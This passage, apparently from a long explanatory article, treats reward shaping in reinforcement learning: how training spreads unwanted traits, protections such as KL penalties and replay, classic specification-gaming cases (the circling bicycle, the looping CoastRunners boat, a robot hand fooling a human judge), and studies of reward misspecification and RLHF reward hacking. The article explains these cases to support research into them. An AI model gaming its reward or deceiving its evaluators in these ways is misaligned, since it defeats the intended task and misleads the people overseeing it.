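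A general rule follows from the same formula. Let s(x) be 1 for outputs with the habit and 0 for the rest, and let k stand for 1/β. As k increases, each probability π*(x) changes at the rate π*(x)(r(x) − r̄), where r̄ is the current average reward. The frequency T of the habit therefore changes at the rate

dT/dk = Σ π*(x) s(x) (r(x) − r̄) = Cov(s, r)

which is the covariance of the habit with the reward. For a habit that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p)d, where p is its present frequency and d is the difference in average reward between outputs with and without it. In the example it starts at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and has nearly doubled by the time the habit reaches 23%. A habit that is becoming common therefore speeds up until it reaches half of all outputs. A habit with a frequency of zero cannot grow, however much reward it would have earned. *Shaping the exploration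 of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related practical point that a reward can act only on behaviour that the agent tries during training.

Training can change how common a trait is even if the trait doesn't affect reward. In the table experiment, Soubki and colleagues gave each possible answer a hidden quality and made the chance of reward depend only on that quality. They then assigned a trait that was more common among good answers in one case and among bad answers in the other. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common in the first case and less common in the second.

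They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on a correct answer. After 100 updates, the researchers tested whether swapping one wrong hint for another changed the model's answers. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, were almost unaffected by them. This fits the covariance argument, since the sample question has four options and a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. But the test hints were always wrong, so following them could not earn a reward. The habit must have carried over from the training questions, through the same shared weights that spoiled situation B.

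To track such changes, Soubki and colleagues use an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let ω be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω under the old policy is 1, so the change in a trait's average level is

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

(A second term appears if the trait score of a given output can change, as it can when the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network.) In the hint experiment, estimates from this equation came within 0.033 of the measured changes. Because the equation is true by definition for every update, whatever caused it, this match shows only that a sample of outputs is enough to estimate the covariance. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) classes the equation as accounting, not as a law of how things evolve. Nobody can calculate ω until the update has happened,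 and Soubki and colleagues say that the equation does not forecast training.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a prediction. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and followed 15 features of its internal activity, chosen by their correlation with reward before training. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative correlation less active, but the correlation did not predict how much a feature would change. Most of the change happened within about five updates, while the model's accuracy continued to improve after that.

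A designer who sees an unwanted habit spreading will want to know which part of the training is responsible. For a reward with two parts, the covariance separates neatly:

Cov(s, R + F) = Cov(s, R) + Cov(s, F)

Suppose the habit that scored 0.1 higher overall scored 0.05 lower on the task reward R and 0.15 higher on the shaping reward F. Its covariance is then −0.0045 with R and +0.0135 with F, so the shaping reward is the part to repair. This split assumes that training follows the reward exactly, but interference and random variation between runs also affect real training.

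*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) addresses the same question for language models. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues argue that measuring these pressures would help researchers compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. They consider it crucial to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address the root cause. They report verifying the framework empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines.

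Once the designer knows about a habit, they can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest this but don't test it. In the example at 1/β = 10, a penalty of 0.05 would let the habit rise to 15%, 0.1 would keep it at 10%, and 0.3 would cut it to about 1.5%. This is reward shaping used to repair a side effect of retraining, and as with other reward shaping, someone has to choose the size.

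### What the protections cost

Other protections, such as the KL penalty, don't require a list of bad habits. The penalty helps because, in the formula for π*, two outputs with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities don't change. If passing the pear tree on the left and on the right score equally well, the retrained robot chooses between them in the same proportion as the old one did. A higher β also slows the growth of hitchhiking habits.

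It also slows the wanted change. Suppose the old robot goes around the flower bed on only 1% of trips, and the new objective gives those trips 1 point more than the others. Suppose 10% of trips on each route also show an irrelevant habit that happens to score 0.1 points higher. The optimum for four values of β is as follows.

| β | Trips around the bed | Trips with the irrelevant habit |
|---|---|---|
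| 1 | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 23% |
| 0.02 | about 100% | 94% |

At β = 1, retraining preserves the old behaviour, including its fault. At β = 0.1, the robot avoids the flowers, but the irrelevant habit becomes more than twice as common. The designer can do better by keeping β at 1 and raising the advantage of the long route from 1 point to 10. The robot then goes around the bed on 99.6% of trips, while the habit stays at 10.9%. In this model, a large, specific change to the reward with a strong KL penalty disturbs other behaviour less than a small change with a weak penalty. However, the larger reward would also strengthen any habits that are more common on the long route.

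The result also assumes that training can adjust each output's probability freely, which shared weights prevent. In the example with two weights, a KL penalty computed only in situation A pulls the weights back along the same line, (1, 1). If it stops them halfway, at (−1, 1), the probability of driving on is 0.50 in A and 0.73 in B. The penalty reduces the unwanted change on the clear path only by also reducing the protection of the flowers. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties in practice often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance.

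Replay deals with interference more directly by mixing old situations into the new training. Updates in A push the weights down along (1, 1), while updates in B push the second weight back up. Four units of each take the weights from (0, 2) to (−4, 2), which is correct for both situations. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* notes that developers of language models interleave different training objectives, typically to guard against forgetting.

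Replay requires additional training and a record of what the robot should do in the old situations. If that record consists of the old robot's trips, someone has to remove the ones through the flower bed. Replay protects only the behaviour in the record, so if the robot never met a child on the recorded trips, it gets no practice at stopping for one. Replay also works only if the policy can tell the situations apart. Without the number for flowers, A and B would look identical to the robot, and no weights could make it behave differently in the two.

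Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which does not need the old situations during the new training. Before retraining begins, the program measures how much each weight matters for the old behaviour. It then charges for changing the important ones. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the quantity that training minimises, written here with "old" and "new" for the two tasks:

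L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, which falls as performance improves. θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,old is its value before retraining, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which depends on how much small changes to the weight affect the probabilities of the policy's choices.

For the robot with two weights, the importance of weight i in a given situation is P(1 − P)xᵢ². In B, where the old behaviour was right, this gives 0 for the first weight and 0.105 for the second, so the protection penalises only changes to the second. With a large λ, training in A leaves the second weight near 2 and lowers the first until the robot stops driving into the flowers. This happens near (−4, 2), a setting that training in A alone did not reach.

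In a real network, many weights usually matter for both the old behaviour and the new, so a large λ obstructs the change the designer wants. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication on image-recognition tasks, found that the method greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed new learning.

The importance measure also does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. If the designer computes it over all the old robot's trips, half of them in A and half in B, the first weight has an importance of about 0.05 instead of 0. The old robot drove through the flowers because that weight was zero, and the penalty would now help keep it at zero. To avoid this, the designer has to exclude the trips through the flower bed and any other faulty behaviour, including faults nobody has noticed yet.

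## Experiments in which added rewards taught the wrong behaviour

The robot that paces in front of the door is only a worked example, but researchers have seen trained agents behave in much the same way. A few of those cases appear in almost every discussion of reward shaping, though later accounts are often unclear about what the reward was. This matters here because one of the best-known agents learned the wrong behaviour from a reward that nobody had added.

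### Four early cases

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They admit that this "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", as quoted in *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021). On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it 60 metres back without penalty. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained, the agent would earn more from 17 laps than from riding all the way to the goal.

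Ng and colleagues relayed a similar account of a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stay beside it and vibrate, touching it over and over. They traced well-known "bugs" of this kind to added rewards that are not differences of potentials.

The block-stacking arm went wrong in a different way. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, because random movements almost never end in a stack, so the researchers added smaller rewards for the earlier stages. In the final version, reaching the first brick earned 0.125, lifting it at least 3 cm earned 0.25 and stacking it earned 1.

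Three unexpected failures occurred during the design of these rewards. In one, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down. In another, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In the third, it held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

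The third failure may have occurred even though the reward ranked the outcomes correctly. Under the final values, a stacked brick earns four times as much per step as a lifted one, so stacking has the higher return. If the earlier version used similar values, the arm had settled on a fairly good policy, and its reward would have had to drop briefly before it found the better one. A designer watching the arm could not tell this from a case where the reward really did favour holding on to the brick.

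In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent played CoastRunners, a boat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

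Krakovna and colleagues present the boat as an example of badly designed reward shaping. By OpenAI's account, though, the points for the targets were the boat's only reward, used as a proxy for the intended task, and were not added to an existing reward. Removing the bicycle's progress bonus would still have left a reward for reaching the goal, but removing the boat's points would have left it with nothing to learn from. The boat shows what can happen when a designer measures the wrong thing, and it is weaker evidence against adding a term to a reward that is already right.

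By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of agents that met an objective as written but not as intended. Some exploited faults in a simulator, and one placed its hand between the camera and an object so that a human judge thought it was holding the object. These examples show that such failures happen with many kinds of reward, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the collection leaves out rewards that worked.

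### Nine deliberately flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, investigated when flawed rewards lead to bad behaviour, which they said nobody had studied systematically. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a "true" reward for each task, trained agents on flawed substitutes for it, nine in all, and measured how well the agents did on the true reward. They varied the agents' capability mostly by changing the size of the networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

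With five of the nine substitute rewards, larger networks ended up with less true reward. The kind of flaw seems to have mattered. Four of the substitutes measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight, and the true reward dropped with only one of these four, which penalized lane changes too little. Another four measured something different from what was intended, and the true reward dropped with three of them. The last measured traffic speed only near a merge, and the true reward dropped with that one too. A flower-bed penalty of the wrong size is a wrong weight, the kind of flaw that least often lowered the true reward. But nine rewards that the researchers wrote themselves are too few to establish a rule.

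In four of the five cases the drop was sudden. In the clearest example, a self-driving car had to join a highway from a ramp. The true objective included a short average journey time, but the substitute rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

Suppose that 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp all average 25 metres per second when the car on the ramp merges. If that car stops instead and the others can then average 27, the mean over all 21 rises to 25.7, so the reward is higher even though one car stays on the ramp. The smaller networks had not learned to do this, so a designer who tested only those would have seen the right behaviour and had no warning that larger ones would behave differently. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions,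 and they conclude that extrapolating from weaker agents is not enough to predict what stronger ones will do.

Other increases in capability could also do harm. When the agent had finer control of the cars' acceleration, the substitute reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, an agent penalized too lightly for jerky movement at first improved on both rewards, but with more training it did worse on the true one. The paper's summary lists that substitute reward among the four harmless ones, so whether a reward is judged harmful can depend on how long training lasts.

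Agents can exploit the difference between a substitute reward and the true reward even when the two are strongly correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on policies from early in training and on fully trained ones, and found that it was usually strong and positive, yet agents still exploited the difference. The correlation was negative only in the merging task where speed replaced journey time. Checking the correlation can miss a bad substitute because it describes the situations that one policy gets into, and further training takes the agent into others.

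They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted smaller network. The best detector for one task was often poor at another. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Some of the five failures are debatable, because the researchers decided what the true reward was. In the insulin task, the substitute reward was based on the patient's medical risk, and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, which made treatment more expensive even after counting the hospital visits it prevented, but many patients would call that a success. In the epidemic task, larger networks kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by acting early, and they lost true reward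 because early restrictions are politically unpopular. Both results show that an agent neglects whatever its reward leaves out, though neither is as clear a failure as the burning boat in the lagoon.

### One distance signal, added in different ways

Pan and colleagues replaced whole rewards, whereas Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, isolated the effect of adding a term to a correct one. They kept the tasks, the learning algorithm and its settings fixed and changed only the added reward. They also registered their conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs began, so they could not choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

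In both tasks, the agent starts in one corner of a 9×9 grid and must reach the opposite corner through the single opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 squares. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks with every step taken, and an episode stops after 324 steps.

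The researchers compared agents that received only this task reward with agents that also received a reward based on distance. Two of the added rewards were differences of potentials, with a potential of −1 at the start that rises to 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance, ignoring walls and lava, and the other used the shortest path around them. A third added reward, the naive progress bonus, also used the straight-line distance but rewarded the agent for getting closer without penalising it for moving away, like the reward in the circling bicycle experiment.

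The experiments covered 16 combinations of task, view and reward, with ten agents trained from different random starts in each, for 160 runs in all. The algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. None of the 20 agents with the progress bonus learned either task. When they took their preferred actions, they moved in loops in almost every episode. Stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning again takes six actions, and repeating this forever earns about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, roughly as much as a trip to the goal.

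The table below shows the results for LavaCrossing. The last column gives the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps. A run counts as never having learned if its final success rate was below 10%.

| View | Added reward | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | None | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| 7×7 | Progress bonus | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
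| 7×7 | Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| 7×7 | Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| 5×5 | None | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| 5×5 | Straight-line potential | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| 5×5 | Shortest-path potential | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

The agents with the progress bonus died least often, presumably because they kept going round in loops. They were also the only group that never reached the goal, so anyone who judged the agents by deaths alone would have picked the wrong group.

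On the main measure, the success rate averaged over all of training, agents given the shortest-path potential beat unaided agents by 27 percentage points with the larger view and 35 with the smaller. After correction for multiple comparisons, the first difference is barely significant (p = 0.0499) and the second is clearly significant (p = 0.007). Unaided agents mostly failed because they never found the opening. Of their episodes that ran out of time, 88% ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential leads agents through the opening, but a straight line usually leads into the barrier, and the straight-line potential made no detectable difference to success on this task.

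With a wall in place of the lava, shaping had little benefit. Agents with the larger view already succeeded almost every time without it. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning by 12 points on the same measure (p = 0.002). Both potentials have the form that the theorem requires, so shaping can slow learning even when it is theoretically safe.

### Why safe shaping led agents into lava

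The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths with the larger view and tripled them with the smaller. This is partly because Grześ's rule sets the potential of terminal states to zero, which gives lava the same potential as the goal.

If the agent stands next to the lava, halfway to the goal, where the potential is −0.5, a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. The best available step towards the goal earns about 0.12, so the agent gets about four times as much shaping reward for dying as for making progress.

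Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same total discounted reward whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so avoiding the lava is still optimal. But an agent that has never reached the goal has only the 0.5 reward to learn from.

Raising the potential by 1 on every ordinary square would make stepping into lava a loss, but it would also make stepping into the goal a loss, because the rule gives good and bad endings the same potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead tried to fix this by lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. The opening lies in the same row as the lava, so the change also made the only safe way through less attractive.

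The terminal rule cannot fully explain the rise in deaths, because it gives a similar reward for dying under the shortest-path potential, where deaths rose much less with the larger view. A straight line to the goal usually crosses the lava, so the straight-line potential probably also brings the agent to the lava's edge more often. The researchers predicted the rise in deaths from the algebra but treat the death rates as exploratory, because their registered tests concerned success.

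### Runs that never learned

On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, every unaided agent learned the task, but three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never did. Those three went round in loops until time ran out. The other seven reached success rates of at least 94%, again measured over training as a whole.

One possible cause of the failures was a small reward for standing still, like the one the delivery robot would collect among the flowers. At the starting distance, with γ = 0.99, this reward is 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over 324 steps before discounting. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (about 2.5 to 2.8) than episodes that reached the goal (about 2.1). Discounting removes this advantage over a whole episode, but PPO learns largely from shorter stretches.

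Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by raising the potential by 1 on all ordinary squares, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, and the ten did worse on average than agents with no shaping, so the reward for standing still cannot be the only cause. The researchers suggest that an agent with a small view may be unable to estimate values that depend on its position in the whole grid, or that the program's automatic rescaling of rewards may be the cause. They tested neither idea, and the cause remains unknown.

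The study covers only two small grids and one algorithm, with standard settings that nobody tuned for the different rewards. With only ten runs per condition, the margins of error are wide, and the researchers could not tell whether the size of the view changes the benefit of shaping. Both potentials also use a map that the agent never sees, so some of the benefit of the shortest-path potential may come from this extra information, which a designer could supply in other ways. The result for the progress bonus is much firmer, because all 20 runs failed and the straight-line potential used the same distances.

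### Shaping that worked

The block-stacking arm eventually learned its task through shaping. With rewards for reaching and grasping, it learned to grasp but got no further. It learned to stack when Popov and colleagues added terms that rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and as the brick neared its place on the stack. The trained policies succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. All the agents also learned within a million steps without shaping, using only the plain reward for stacking, when training episodes started partway through successful attempts by an already trained controller. This avoids the risk of a badly designed bonus, but it requires someone or something that can already do the task.

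Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, compared two ways of using the same kind of advice from a small vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. The model looked at pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm at work and judged which was closer to the goal. A second network learned from these choices to score single pictures. One group of agents received this score as an added reward, and another received it as a potential.

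On the five main tasks, agents with the potential learned faster than agents with only the task reward. The directly added score did about as well on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, but interfered with learning a good policy on the other three. A hand-designed reward meant to speed up learning also led to worse policies than the potential on one task, pressing a button. Each average covers only five runs, but the results agree with the grid experiment that a signal that does harm as a plain bonus can be useful as a difference of potentials.

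The model often gave poor advice. It chose the right picture 59% of the time for the button task and did no better than chance for opening a drawer or a door. The potential brought only a slight improvement on the drawer and door tasks. Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. When every label was wrong, agents started more slowly but still learned the door task and finished ahead of agents with no shaping. The researchers suspect that any added signal makes the agent explore more. If so, some of the gain in their main results may have come from extra exploration rather than good advice.

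A designer can also stop an agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly by giving it only once. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) trained agents to follow written instructions in a grid world, such as putting one object next to another. The agent received a bonus for completing a simpler step, such as going to the first object, but only once per episode for each kind of step. The researchers chose this limit with the circling bicycle in mind.

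If the agent completed the whole instruction, the program subtracted the bonuses at the last step, scaled for discounting as in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. Successful episodes therefore keep their original returns, and the agent gains nothing by taking a detour to collect bonuses on the way to the goal. Mirchandani and colleagues report that their agents needed less experience than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or with an earlier language-based shaping method.

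Shaping can also help prevent reward hacking in language models. Their reward usually comes from a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, and training can push its scores far beyond the range in which they are reliable. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu et al., 2025) recommends a reward with an upper limit. The method subtracts a reference answer's score from the answer's score and passes the difference through the logistic function. An answer 2 points above the reference earns 0.88, and one 10 points above earns almost exactly 1. The last 8 points, which are the most likely to reflect a flaw in the scoring network, add only 0.12. This is shaping in the broad sense, since it transforms the reward and adds nothing to it.

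### From test rewards to real ones

Unlike the bicycle example, the grid experiment isolates the cause of the wrong behaviour. The agents with the progress bonus and those with the straight-line potential differed only in the form of the added reward, so the form must have caused the loops, at least in those two tasks with that algorithm.

Experiments of this kind cannot be used to estimate how often an engineer's added reward will go wrong. Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose a progress bonus already known from theory to be dangerous. An estimate would require a sample of rewards that people wrote in a real attempt to get a task done.

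In the experiments with robots, grids and the bicycle, the designers also used shaping to speed up learning and trained their agents from the beginning, whereas the delivery robot has already learned its task. A penalty for entering the flower bed carries less risk of a profitable loop, because the robot earns nothing by entering repeatedly. The main danger is that the robot stays at the gate, as in the slippery garden, and none of these experiments tested for that.

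## Studies of how people choose and tune rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. The study worked out the reward in detail for ten of them, usually with help from their authors.

Eight of the ten teams described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. These figures suggest that tuning rewards by hand is common, at least among researchers, but they don't show whether it produces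 good rewards.

### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks for judging a reward. Four identify faults in the reward itself: unsafe shaping, a ranking of outcomes that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that show up in trained agents' behaviour. The other four identify warning signs: missing considerations, considerations counted twice, design by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

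"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" classifies at least 13 of the 19 publications it reviews as using shaping, with terms for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. None of the eight shaping publications it examines closely separates the shaping reward from the task reward or discusses policy invariance. The classification takes some judgement, since keeping out of the oncoming lane could be a hint about avoiding crashes or part of what the designer wants.

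Knox and colleagues tested how ten rewards ranked outcomes by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the rewards allowed the comparison, and seven gave the crash a higher return. One of those seven, from the paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 times the collision damage, which was measured from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometre route, its calculated return was 501 for the crash and 0 for staying parked.

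The other two rewards ranked these outcomes correctly, so the question became how much risk they allowed. One was for crossing an intersection. The agent lost 0.01 on every step of 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and waiting have the same expected return when

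−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835. That is about 5.06 successful trips for every crash. Each trip covers about 20 metres and the crash happens halfway through one, so the car drives about 110 metres per collision. Any agent that crashes less often than that earns more than a parked car. (The calculation leaves out discounting. With γ = 0.99 per step, the distance rises only to about 145 metres.)

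Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

These figures do not predict how often the trained cars crash. Under both the CARLA reward and the intersection reward, a safe arrival earns more than a crash, so an agent that can avoid crashing without losing other reward should do so. The fault matters when driving safely means making less progress, or when the only safe choice is not to drive.

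A larger crash penalty would correct the intersection reward. By the same equation, requiring 1,000 kilometres between crashes takes a penalty of about 90,000 instead of 10. But with a penalty that large, an untrained agent that crashes constantly would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. A designer correcting an agent that has already learned its task can use the first option.

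*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general method for validating driving rewards. It calls for an automatic one because driving is so complex that checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues watched 30 participants from four American research universities, who each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The participants included 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates, so "experts" here means people with research experience or an in-depth course in the subject. Each participant received $40, plus another $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

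The agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the task exactly, and every algorithm available to participants could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping.

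For 53% of them, the final reward failed to express the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards (83%) worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being hungry was better than being thirsty, so they set the reward to 1 for neither, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and −1 for both. Under this reward, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step. If it instead walks nine steps to the food without becoming thirsty, eats for about ten steps and walks nine steps back hungry and thirsty, it earns roughly 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

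Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each situation was, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this approach the main cause of the invalid rewards. The progress bonus in the grid experiments also fails to account for how rewards add up.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

The study also looked for overfitting, meaning that a reward works with the algorithm and settings used to tune it but poorly with others. The researchers trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if a reward that participant had rejected did clearly better with at least one of the three. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants who could be assessed (68%) chose an overfitted reward.

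That figure depends on a low threshold for "clearly better", a difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four steps without hunger per episode. The test also left out the participants' own algorithms, so some participants may simply have chosen a poor reward that was no better in their own setup. Some gaps were large, though. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted another that scored 1,031.

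In more systematic computational experiments, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task, with ten agents per reward and setting. They ranked the rewards by score and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.04 to 0.12 between different discount factors and 0.11 between two learning rates. They also used four algorithms to train agents on 107 rewards that participants had written. τ was 0.25 between the rankings for PPO and A2C, both policy-gradient methods, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for every other pair of algorithms. The plain task reward ranked first with both PPO and A2C.

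Averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise lowers rank correlations, so the true correlations may be higher than these. But in 1,000 further runs, one reward still scored several times as much at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.99. A designer who finds a good penalty by trial and error may have to search again after changing the algorithm or its settings.

Audits and user studies like these can show common practice and typical mistakes, but not how often a faulty reward harms anyone, because the researchers examined published papers and an hour's work on a toy problem rather than deployed agents. A company might catch the same mistakes in testing, or it might make different ones. The grid also had a known correct score, which is unusual, whereas in driving people would first have to agree on what to measure.

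### Game designers and the weight of style

The designers in Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* have a problem closer to the delivery robot's. A game character has already learned to reach a goal behind two walls, but it scrapes along them in a way no human player would. The usual remedy is to add a style reward for keeping away from the walls:

total reward = A × style reward + B × task reward

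If A is too small, the character's behaviour doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the character goes to the spot farthest from the walls and stays there. Each attempt can take hours of training, and the researchers call the search for a ratio "laborious and mind-numbingly boring".

One group of researchers tried to replace parts of the work of choosing and tuning rewards. A designer watches pairs of short clips and picks the clip in each pair that is closer to the desired style, and a network learns a style reward from these choices. Training then continues from the existing policy, which takes far less time than starting again. In the researchers' navigation task, 50 comparisons were enough.

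At first the style reward overwhelmed the task, but converting it to potential-based shaping kept task performance high while the character still showed the desired style. This is slightly puzzling, because the theorem implies that a fully trained agent would return to the shortest path along the walls. Perhaps training stopped before that happened, or the implementation didn't follow the theorem exactly.

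Finally, they let the designer state the lowest acceptable task reward instead of a ratio. If the agent loses one point per second, a minimum of −15 means it must arrive within 15 seconds. The program gives style its full weight at the agent's starting task reward and reduces that weight linearly to zero as the task reward falls to the minimum. With a minimum of −15, an agent that started at −10 and has slowed to −12.5 would train with half the full style weight.

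In tests with five different minimums, the program kept the task reward above the minimum, and the character stayed farther from the walls when the minimum was lower. When the minimum was set at the starting performance, the character hardly moved away from the walls. For the delivery robot, a minimum return of 5.5 would allow the long route, worth 5.90, but a minimum of 6 would not.

The designer still has to recognise the right style and decide how much performance to give up for it, but both are easier than choosing the value of A. Microsoft Research had not yet tested the system with game designers, and its researchers played that role themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but not that it saves a designer time.

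### Letting the program choose the weight

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, proposed a way for the program to set the weight of a shaping reward as it trains. The agent receives

R(s, a) + z(s, a) F(s, a)

where z is a learned weight that can differ between situations and actions. Training alternates between two levels. At the lower level, the policy learns from the combined reward. At the upper level, the program adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns more task reward.

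The hard part is working out how a change in z will affect the policy. One of their three methods looks at a single update. The shaping reward pushes the policy's weights along its own gradient, g_F, with a strength proportional to z. If z is just one number and α is the learning rate, raising z slightly changes the task return at a rate of about

α g_R · g_F

where g_R is the gradient of the task return after the update. This is the same kind of inner product that described interference between situations. If the two rewards push the policy in similar directions, z rises. If they conflict, z falls, and it can go below zero, which turns a penalty into a bonus.

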